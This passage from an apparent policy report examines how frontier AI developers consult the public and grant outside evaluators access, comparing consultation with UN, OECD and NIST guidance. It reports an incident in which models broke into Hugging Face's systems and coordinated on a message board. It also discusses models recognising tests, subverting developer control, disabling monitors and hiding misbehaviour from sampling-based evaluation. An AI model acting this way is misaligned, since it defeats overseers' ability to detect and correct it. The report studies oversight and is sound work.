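A consultation's effect is easiest to judge if the developer records its plan beforehand and what it changed afterwards. The developer need not do everything people ask. If residents want a six-month delay and the developer allows two months, it should record the request, the decision and the reason, not only that a consultation took place.

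Finally, the developer should report back to participants. Arnstein quotes a woman tired of surveys: "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions". Some of the surveys may have led to changes that nobody told her about. Before the June release, the developer should tell the residents and engineers which safeguards it added, which requests it refused and where they can complain if something goes wrong.

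Timing deserves the most weight because a developer can't consult people before a decision it has already made, whereas it can make up for a missed reply by sending one late. Even a consultation that passes all six tests may produce a bad decision, because well-informed people who are free to speak can still be wrong.

### How the tests compare with international standards

These ideas are fairly common. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to consult meaningfully with potentially affected groups. The OECD's standards, which are aligned with the UN principles, ask for two-way engagement in good faith. The AI Risk Management Framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less specific and, like the other two, voluntary.

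| Test | UN Guiding Principles | OECD guidance | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enough to alter a decision | Yes, before major decisions such as a product launch | Yes, before major decisions that may affect people | Regular feedback, but no deadline |
| Adequate information | Partly, through public reporting | Yes: timely, truthful and complete | Partly, through documentation |
| Fair selection | Partly: affected groups, with attention to vulnerable people | Partly: priority for those most affected and most vulnerable | Weakly: "relevant AI actors" |
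| Freedom to disagree | Implied | Implied by good faith | Not specified |
| Recorded effect | Yes: companies act on findings and track the results | Partly: companies respond to people's views and track results | Partly: input informs documented plans |
| Reply to participants | Partly: companies report on their response, especially to people who raise concerns | Partly: engagement is two-way | Weakly: channels for reporting problems |

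The OECD's guidance comes closest to meeting the six tests, although it doesn't require a company to let anyone else choose the participants. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the guidance also calls for engagement before deployment and for grievance mechanisms, which would let people complain after a consultation ends.

The NIST framework leaves more room for token efforts. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the largest models and reproduces its main categories. One of these has organisations assess a system's impacts using feedback from people "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system". A colleague from another department would fit that description. In their own list of priorities, Barrett and colleagues mention affected communities mainly as an audience for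 developers' risk reports, which counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder.

The OECD acknowledges that a company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to consult people at every stage of each one. It suggests consulting at a higher level and applying the lessons to individual products, with product-specific consultation perhaps only for high-risk uses. Confidentiality can also justify withholding some details. But frontier developers should still consult outsiders, since they release only a few major models a year and say themselves that these models could cause catastrophes.

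### How commercial practice departs from the guidance

Kallina and colleagues compared what organisations recommend with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups but not companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most survey questions were about one real system the person had worked on, which makes the answers more useful than general opinions about good practice.

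The guidance mostly recommends involving outsiders to share power. Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted to rebalance who makes decisions, 26 wanted to better understand the setting in which people would use a system, and 22 hoped to anticipate risks better. The practitioners' most common reason was instead to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), while 48% wanted to make the system easier to use and only 11% wanted to give agency to the people it affected.

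They chose participants accordingly. Typical users took part in 58% of cases, outside domain experts in 23%, affected people who didn't use the system in 11%, and the general public in 4%.

The percentages imply that 37 respondents expected their system to affect the general public, but only three of them involved the public. Forty-two expected it to affect non-users, and six of them involved non-users. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve groups they expected to affect. However, only five people in the whole survey had involved the public, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

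Outsiders also came in late. The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing, each at just over 40%. By the time a company runs these tests, it has usually settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its intended users or with the non-users it would affect.

Eight of the ten saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what outsiders might tell them. Seven said the findings could clash with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared mainly about bad press. Under such pressures, a consultation could pass the tests of timing, information and selection and still have no effect.

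The survey describes the AI industry in general, so it can't show how Anthropic or OpenAI consults people about severe risks. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most respondents were men, most lived in Europe, and about two-thirds of the systems were for use inside organisations. The recruitment notices also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it. If so, the industry as a whole may do worse than these figures suggest.

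Lack of time and money explains some of the gap. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours, but thought this was better than nothing. It may be, if the two hours fix a real problem and the company describes them honestly. But it can be worse than nothing if the company then presents its decision as one the public helped make, which critics call participation-washing, because people who object will find it harder to be heard.

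Kallina and colleagues think legal pressure could improve matters, but their data suggest that the wording of the law would be important. A law that simply requires "engagement" may mostly lead companies to involve their own legal and compliance teams more. Companies in regulated industries involved these teams about twice as often as other companies did (59% against 29%). They also involved affected non-users more often (17% against 5%), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

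### What developers have asked the public

Frontier developers have run some public exercises that went well beyond user testing. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles for their behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative constitution. The participants were chosen to resemble the adult population.

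*Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the results of asking members of the public to help write principles for an AI model. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers removed some statements, such as duplicates and irrelevant ones, and turned those with broad support into principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

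Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this work.

This does fairly well on the six tests. People gave their views before the experimental models were trained, they could propose and reject statements, and Anthropic published the results. Selection is weaker, because Claude has users all over the world and the participants were all American. Voting on short statements also gives people little chance to learn about a subject or change their minds. Because the organisers looked for broad agreement, the method was poorly suited to questions that deeply divide the public. Anthropic alone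 decided how much of the result to use in its products.

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried out methods such as online deliberation and ways of summarising a large group's opinions. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to build on the work. The grants led to no commitment to change a model, which is reasonable for research into how to consult people, but such research should not count as a consultation.

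The new team's later work had a more direct effect. *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that they mostly matched. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some of them, and explained why it had postponed or rejected others.

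Of these three exercises, OpenAI's survey does best on recorded effect and reply, because outsiders can compare the proposals with the changes. It still ranks as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt. Participants could influence how a model answers a sensitive question, but not whether OpenAI should train the next model or how dangerous that model is allowed to be. Anthropic's exercise had the same limit. Both exercises are good evidence that a developer can consult 1,000 people and use some of what they say, but neither shows that the public has had any influence on a safety framework's risk thresholds.

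### Are severe risks a matter for experts?

One defence of this gap is that severe risks are too technical for the public. Most people can't judge whether a model would help someone make a virus more dangerous, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to share. Surveying 1,000 people who know nothing about virology would not improve the estimate of that risk, and might make it worse if the developer gave their answers the same weight as a specialist's.

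This is right about the estimate, but a developer also has to decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable. Suppose experts conclude that releasing a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, which averages out to five deaths a year. Suppose the model would also speed up medical research enough to save ten lives a year. Some people would compare the averages and release the model. Others would give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe, or would object that the people who die may not be the people who benefit. These are disagreements about values, and experts have no special authority to settle them.

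The Frontier Model Forum accepts this point, although its members are the developers. It writes that the final decision on how to trade risks against benefits "requires inclusive public discourse", along with input from diverse stakeholders and suitable governance. It says developers can contribute by being open about their thresholds and how they reach decisions.

The Forum also describes a choice of technical method that involves a value judgement. A developer can measure risk against a fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, or count only the risk its model adds to the dangers that already exist. A fixed baseline may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. But if companies count only the added risk, many small increases can build up, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten developers each add a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, the total is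 about 1 in 1,000. A citizens' panel could discuss whether a company should be allowed to take more risk because its competitors already have, without knowing any virology.

Some objections to public involvement are stronger than the claim that the public knows too little. People's answers can depend on how an organiser words the question. The Turing Institute's workbook describes a citizens' jury as 12 to 24 people who deliberate for two to seven days. A group of that size is too small to represent a country, and it may fall into groupthink. A larger survey can check whether a jury's conclusions are widely shared, but its respondents will have spent less time thinking about the subject.

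Public consultation can be less frequent than model releases. Experts have to estimate the risk again for each new model, but the public's tolerance for a given chance of mass death is unlikely to change every few months. A panel could set a limit once a year, before anyone knows how the next model will score, and developers would compare each new estimate with that limit. This would also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable only after it has seen the results and planned the launch.

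A developer could run such a panel itself, but it would have an interest in the answer and would control the questions. It would also have to decide which country's citizens to ask. An elected government has a better claim to set limits on the risks its citizens bear, and could use a citizens' panel to help decide what those limits should be. It would still have to negotiate with other governments, because a pandemic or a cyberattack that starts with one country's model can do most of its damage in another.

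## When is outside evaluation independent and deep enough to count?

An outside evaluation is useful to the public if the evaluators could have found and reported a serious problem. Someone who buys access to a released model can publish freely but sees almost nothing of how the company works. Evaluators who sit in the company's offices see far more, but the company usually has a say in what they publish. None of the engagements up to December 2026 fully solved the problems of both limited access and company influence over publication, although several produced findings that outsiders could hardly have reached any other way.

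Evaluators have worked with frontier developers at four levels of access. They have tested finished models from outside, reviewed the developer's written reasoning, used non-public information to test internal models, and worked inside the company.

### Testing a finished model

Most outside evaluators use an API, which lets their software send requests to a model over the internet. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June, with much more access than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a version without the usual safeguards, let METR read the model's raw written reasoning, and updated its answers to some of METR's earlier questions.

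If an outside team gets a model to complete a dangerous task, that proves the model can do it, without anyone having to take the developer's word. A failure proves much less, because better elicitation might have succeeded. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test was designed to address.

API testing can't show how the developer's staff use a model, what the model can reach inside the company, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. It may not even show what customers will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own red-teaming had confirmed the fix. UK AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, so the public had only OpenAI's word about the version it released.

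A developer that runs the API may be able to see the evaluator's questions. If it trained a model on them, even by accident, later results would mean little. Google DeepMind has worked on a way to prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

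Models that recognise tests are harder for outside evaluators to assess. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need "white-box" access to counter this, meaning they can inspect and adjust a model's internal workings as well as read its answers. Offering this access over the internet is risky because, as Charnock and colleagues explain, stolen login details could let an attacker copy the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or remove its safety controls. Developers can give evaluators more access without weakening security by having them work on site, using company laptops in a secure room.

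Outside evaluators aren't always free to publish what they find, either. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its text. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, which helps. But a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation, and readers can't tell whether an evaluator softened a sentence to get approval.

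### Reviewing the developer's written case

An evaluator can also review the developer's testing method instead of running its own tests. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. This is especially useful for a downloadable model, because the developer can't recall it after finding a flaw in its tests. METR's recommendations included clear criteria for the danger thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the model card, OpenAI listed which recommendations it had applied and why, so readers could see what effect the advice had.

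A reviewer who sees only the developer's document can find that the developer tested with weak attacks, left out a route to harm, or drew too strong a conclusion from its results. This kind of review takes few resources and can catch a mistake before the developer spends weeks on a badly designed test. But the reviewer can't establish that the developer ran the tests as described, or that the results are correct. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also start from text the company wrote.

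OpenAI asked METR for one material edit to the gpt-oss review. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft when it discussed how OpenAI had followed up the advice on thresholds. METR removed the comparison because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. Still, readers lost some evidence of what the outside advice had changed.

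### Testing internal models with non-public information

METR went considerably further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies controlled them. The companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use and monitoring.

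The terms were better than those for the Sol tests. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one of more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it on the agreements. In a thread that appears in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR explained that each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also stated that nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. Readers can't check such a statement, but they can learn from it whether the evaluator thinks they are missing something.

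This level of access can cover internal models, and it allows comparisons between developers that no company could make alone. For example, METR found that the developers differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal use of computing power.

Outside evaluators find it much harder to confirm that a company's answers match its live systems. If they ask what share of agent activity the company monitors, staff may give an honest but wrong answer because they don't know about a gap in the monitoring. The findings also describe a single month, and by December 2026 they were almost nine months old.

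### Working inside the company

METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 is the best evidence that evaluators can learn things on site that they would miss elsewhere. The weaknesses that METR's one staff member found were new to Anthropic, and METR described some of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably have taken far longer to find them or missed them entirely.

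The pilot was narrow. METR doesn't mention any test of whether staff reviewed alarms quickly and acted on them, and a monitor provides little protection if nobody reads its alarms. One person couldn't have covered everything in three weeks, so the pilot is better evidence for the method than for any general conclusion about Anthropic's safety.

The evaluators who conducted an investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, had a great deal of material and little time. According to METR's opening statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on site and focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July.

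Charnock and colleagues report that the three reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the models had used to communicate. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 in API credits. They also couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The team could form its own view of how the models had behaved, as intended, but it had much less basis for judging OpenAI's safeguards as a whole.

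Charnock and colleagues divide what evaluators can use on site into infrastructure, staff and documents, and recommend combining them. For example, an evaluator may read in a document that a monitor covers all agent activity, hear about an exception from an engineer, and then test the live system to see how large the exception is. An evaluator with only one of these sources would be more likely to accept a wrong answer.

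Even on site, evaluators may not see normal practice, because staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that the visitors can't read. Companies also face risks, since evaluators may overhear trade secrets and a court could order the disclosure of documents shared with them. These risks are good reasons to require secure laptops and set rules on what evaluators may take home, but they do little to justify hiding an unfavourable finding.

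### The September pledges and the November agreements

After the Hugging Face incident, the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators more permanent access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The outside team would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support rather than a commitment.

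*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published its own terms for outside assessors, which consisted of four areas and seven principles. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, provided the delay has a limit.

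On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research (2026) describes its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects what OpenAI published about all four.

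| Organisation | What it will examine | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who specialise in models' internal workings, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One assessment, with a second agreed in preliminary form |
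| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December |

These assessments cover parts of development that outsiders have rarely seen. METR can sample checkpoints and training records from the run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce gets access to a large number of transcripts, some of OpenAI's internal tests and at least one model that only staff use. This access is a clear improvement on testing a finished model shortly before release.

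This access is also less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

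Apollo's evaluators can talk to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may be the most damaging restriction, because an employee who is worried about a safety problem and doesn't want a manager to know has good reason to avoid the evaluators.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. A cautious start is reasonable for a new kind of arrangement, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

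The agreements also limit publication. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns on site. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI staff use, so the public will learn least about these models, which other forms of outside scrutiny are most likely to miss. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the full version of the report.

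Apollo has somewhat better terms. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees know that isn't documented.

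Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger on continuity, since Amodei promised ongoing access while Apollo and Transluce have agreed end dates. His pledge also sets a higher standard of access than Transluce's terms. Anthropic has evidently allowed outsiders to publish about its internal use of AI. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company, and its November report alarmed some people in the field. But part of this comparison favours Anthropic because it sets a chief executive's promise against signed agreements. It would be fairer to judge the promise after a year, when outsiders can see whether the team still has its desks and what it has published.

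OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and suspects the company is retreating from it. He also welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and, he thinks, chose credible partners. Both reactions seem right, since a company can meet one commitment while falling short of another, and the pilots may still find something important.

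### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September, after the pledges and before the agreements. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Several others work for evaluation organisations, so they have a professional interest in more access. The letter's five conditions are still a fair standard, and the published terms of OpenAI's agreements only partly meet them.

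| The Forum's condition | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent: developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on findings. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts. | Largely met by Transluce, which takes no payment. Less clear for Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part and can say where they disagree. | Four organisations with different specialities take part. |
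| Evaluators are open about methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as security and privacy. | Partly met. Transluce and Apollo have published terms, and Transluce can go to the board's safety committee. Its redaction clause is broader than the Forum's, and it can't publish on internal-only models. |
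| Developers don't retaliate, for instance through lawsuits, and evaluators' funding survives an unflattering report. | Transluce's summary of its terms doesn't mention protection from retaliation. |
| Access matches that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant employees. | Not met, by Transluce's own account. |

The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. Its early adopters include METR, for the report on four companies, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If evaluators describe their terms the same way, readers can compare engagements without interpreting differently worded announcements. But disclosure alone doesn't improve the terms, and an evaluator can report accurately that it had poor access.

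Charnock and colleagues ask for more than the Forum does. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and a named senior employee to be accountable for the developer's response. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan for doing so. These additions are useful because the Forum's conditions mostly concern how evaluators reach and publish a finding, so a developer could meet them all and still do nothing about the findings.

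### Access is not evidence

"Employee-like access" gives outside evaluators an opportunity to investigate, but readers learn little from a developer's announcement of it until they know what the evaluators examined and what they found. The same is true when a system card names a famous evaluator.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to turn access into evidence. The developer makes specific safety claims, and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims for their pilot:

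- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much better than a general statement that the models are safe, because evidence could disprove each one. One clear transcript of a model disabling its monitor during internal use would disprove the claim that no model had attempted subversion. That claim is harder to prove. If evaluators read n randomly chosen sessions of internal use and find no attempt, the true rate of attempts per session, p, could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

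With 3,000 sessions, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If the company ran a million sessions a month, they could still include 1,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators drew the sample themselves and would recognise every attempt. The second assumption is doubtful if a model is trying to hide what it is doing. An honest report would therefore say that evaluators found no attempts in the sessions they read, and give the limit. Evaluators could get stronger evidence if they tested the claim about detection directly, by creating a model that misbehaves and checking whether OpenAI's monitoring catches it.

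Another weakness of testing claims is that the developer may choose narrow ones it expects to pass and leave out the danger that most worries its own staff. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to investigate widely enough to find problems nobody had thought to ask about. METR's freedom to set priorities within OpenAI's training run gives it some room to do this. A good programme would test agreed claims and set aside time for evaluators to follow their own suspicions.

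The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to developers' internal work. In its view, outsiders can help confirm claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, use methods independent of the developer's, and supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that outside assessments protect against blind spots.

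This division of labour is realistic, since six visitors can't replace a company's safety staff, and the company has to control its models every day. But to "complement" the developer's work, outsiders should do more than confirm what the developer already believes. The developer's own tests are most likely to fail where everyone in the company shares a mistaken assumption, so an outsider's different method is most valuable there. Outside assessment would lose much of its purpose if developers treated disagreement as a failure of the process.

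### Are the evaluators independent enough?

The people who evaluate frontier models and those who build them belong to a small professional community. MINT Research notes that Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to study the company's methods for preventing scheming, and its new assignment covers closely related questions. Even an honest evaluator in this position may be lenient, because she may find a former colleague's explanation more convincing than a stranger would.

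Money can create similar pressure. Goodfire is the clearest case. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still find serious problems, and its research could make models safer, but its conclusions deserve less weight than those of an organisation with no commercial interest in OpenAI.

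There are also very few evaluators. METR worked at Anthropic in March, covered four companies in its May report, worked at OpenAI over the summer and returned to Anthropic in October. It is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If METR's methods miss certain problems, or if its staff share a mistaken assumption with the developers, the same error could affect most of the important outside reports. Small teams must choose what to leave out, and they depend on the company's staff to tell them where to look.

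The most serious objection is that companies give this access voluntarily. OpenAI approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and will decide whether to invite anyone back. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose the chance to write another, and this risk can influence organisations that depend on access even if nobody threatens them. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let that company suppress the most important findings.

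Defenders of the present arrangements have good replies to some of these criticisms, including those about money. METR says that it relies on donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It accepts free access and computing credits from developers, which makes it partly dependent on them, since an analysis like the one at OpenAI would otherwise be expensive. But this is much less worrying than a fee that a company could withhold.

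Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with past social ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the necessary skills. They prefer that evaluators disclose their ties, and they suggest rotating evaluators between reviews where there are enough of them. This is probably right for now, because an independent evaluator who couldn't understand the training system would be of little use.

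The evaluators' record also counts in their favour. METR reported weaknesses that Anthropic had missed, and its November report was unflattering to the company. These cases show that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and still get work. They don't show how often evaluators have softened a report or companies have declined to host an evaluator, since outsiders rarely hear about either.

Publishing the access requests that a developer refuses would give it a reason to grant them, though it wouldn't be obliged to. Transluce, for example, will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI turned down an important request, readers would know that the report was weaker as a result, and the company would have to defend its decision.

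Disclosure does less to address the loss of future access, because a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, leaving no evaluator to report what happens next. Donations and strict conflict rules can't solve this, since even a well-funded evaluator needs the company's permission to enter. Mandatory audits would help, and so would having the state assign evaluators, which California's AB 1 proposes. Until a law gives evaluators a right of access that developers can't withdraw, the public will depend on companies continuing to invite evaluators whose findings may embarrass them.

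## How much can a reader learn from what developers publish now?

A reader can learn what the main developers have promised and, in some cases, how dangerous they think their models are. It is much harder to check whether those judgments are right. Anthropic publishes long risk reports that include some of its own failures, but even its readers see only part of the evidence. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

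### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues gave each of the twelve frameworks an overall score, as well as scoring how often companies promise to test. They took their 65 weighted criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers who dispute a score can check its basis.

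The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: which safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
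| Identification: how the company finds risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is tolerable, and which results call for which safeguards | 17% | 39% |

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying one another. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Other high-risk industries have examples of both to follow, so companies can't easily blame these gaps on an immature science.

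Companies have a better excuse on risk analysis, where even the best commitments combined score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which can't be measured. Most also scored close to zero on plans to discover dangers not listed in advance. A reader of these frameworks can learn that a company worries about biological weapons, but not what probability of an attack it would accept.

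The 54% is probably a little too high as a target. Scoring takes judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select scores that were too generous by mistake. No company has shown that it could keep all these commitments at once, either. The benchmark is also disputable, because Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped to write both the framework behind the criteria and the study that applies them. A low score partly means that a company doesn't manage risk the way SaferAI recommends. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

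A bigger limit is that these scores, like those for testing frequency, measure written commitments and not conduct. They can also go out of date. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% applies to a version no longer in force.

The study is most convincing on vague wording. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks are currently more useful for companies' own planning than for outsiders who want to hold companies to account. That seems right whether the top score should have been 34% or 44%.

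### Why other indices can rank companies differently

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in it, across six domains, and many of them are about practices that a safety framework doesn't cover. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores how much companies disclose about their models.

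These differences in scope can change the ranking. Suppose one company writes a precise framework and invites no outside testers, while its rival writes a vague framework and gives outside testers two months with every model. SaferAI's method favours the first company, but an index that gives credit for outside testing could favour the rival. A company that admits to having neither a precise framework nor outside testers could still earn points for transparency.

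A reader interested in testing and outside involvement should therefore look at the items on those subjects, not the overall grades. Even those items show only that a test took place or that the developer disclosed it. To judge whether the developer drew the right conclusion from its tests, someone has to read its argument and see the evidence.

### A sound conclusion with a weak argument

According to METR's *Updates*, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

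In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised draft it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised draft. This is a good use of outside review, but someone who reads only the corrected report will see a better argument than the one Anthropic first published. METR addressed this by describing the differences in an appendix.

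METR's review in May was much more critical. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

One problem was Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of ten people, a mistake like that would move the result by ten percentage points.

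METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether a model could take over research completely. AI could speed up research a great deal before then. For example, if scientists still made every important decision but finished a year's work in six months, their jobs would not have been automated, but new dangers would arrive twice as fast.

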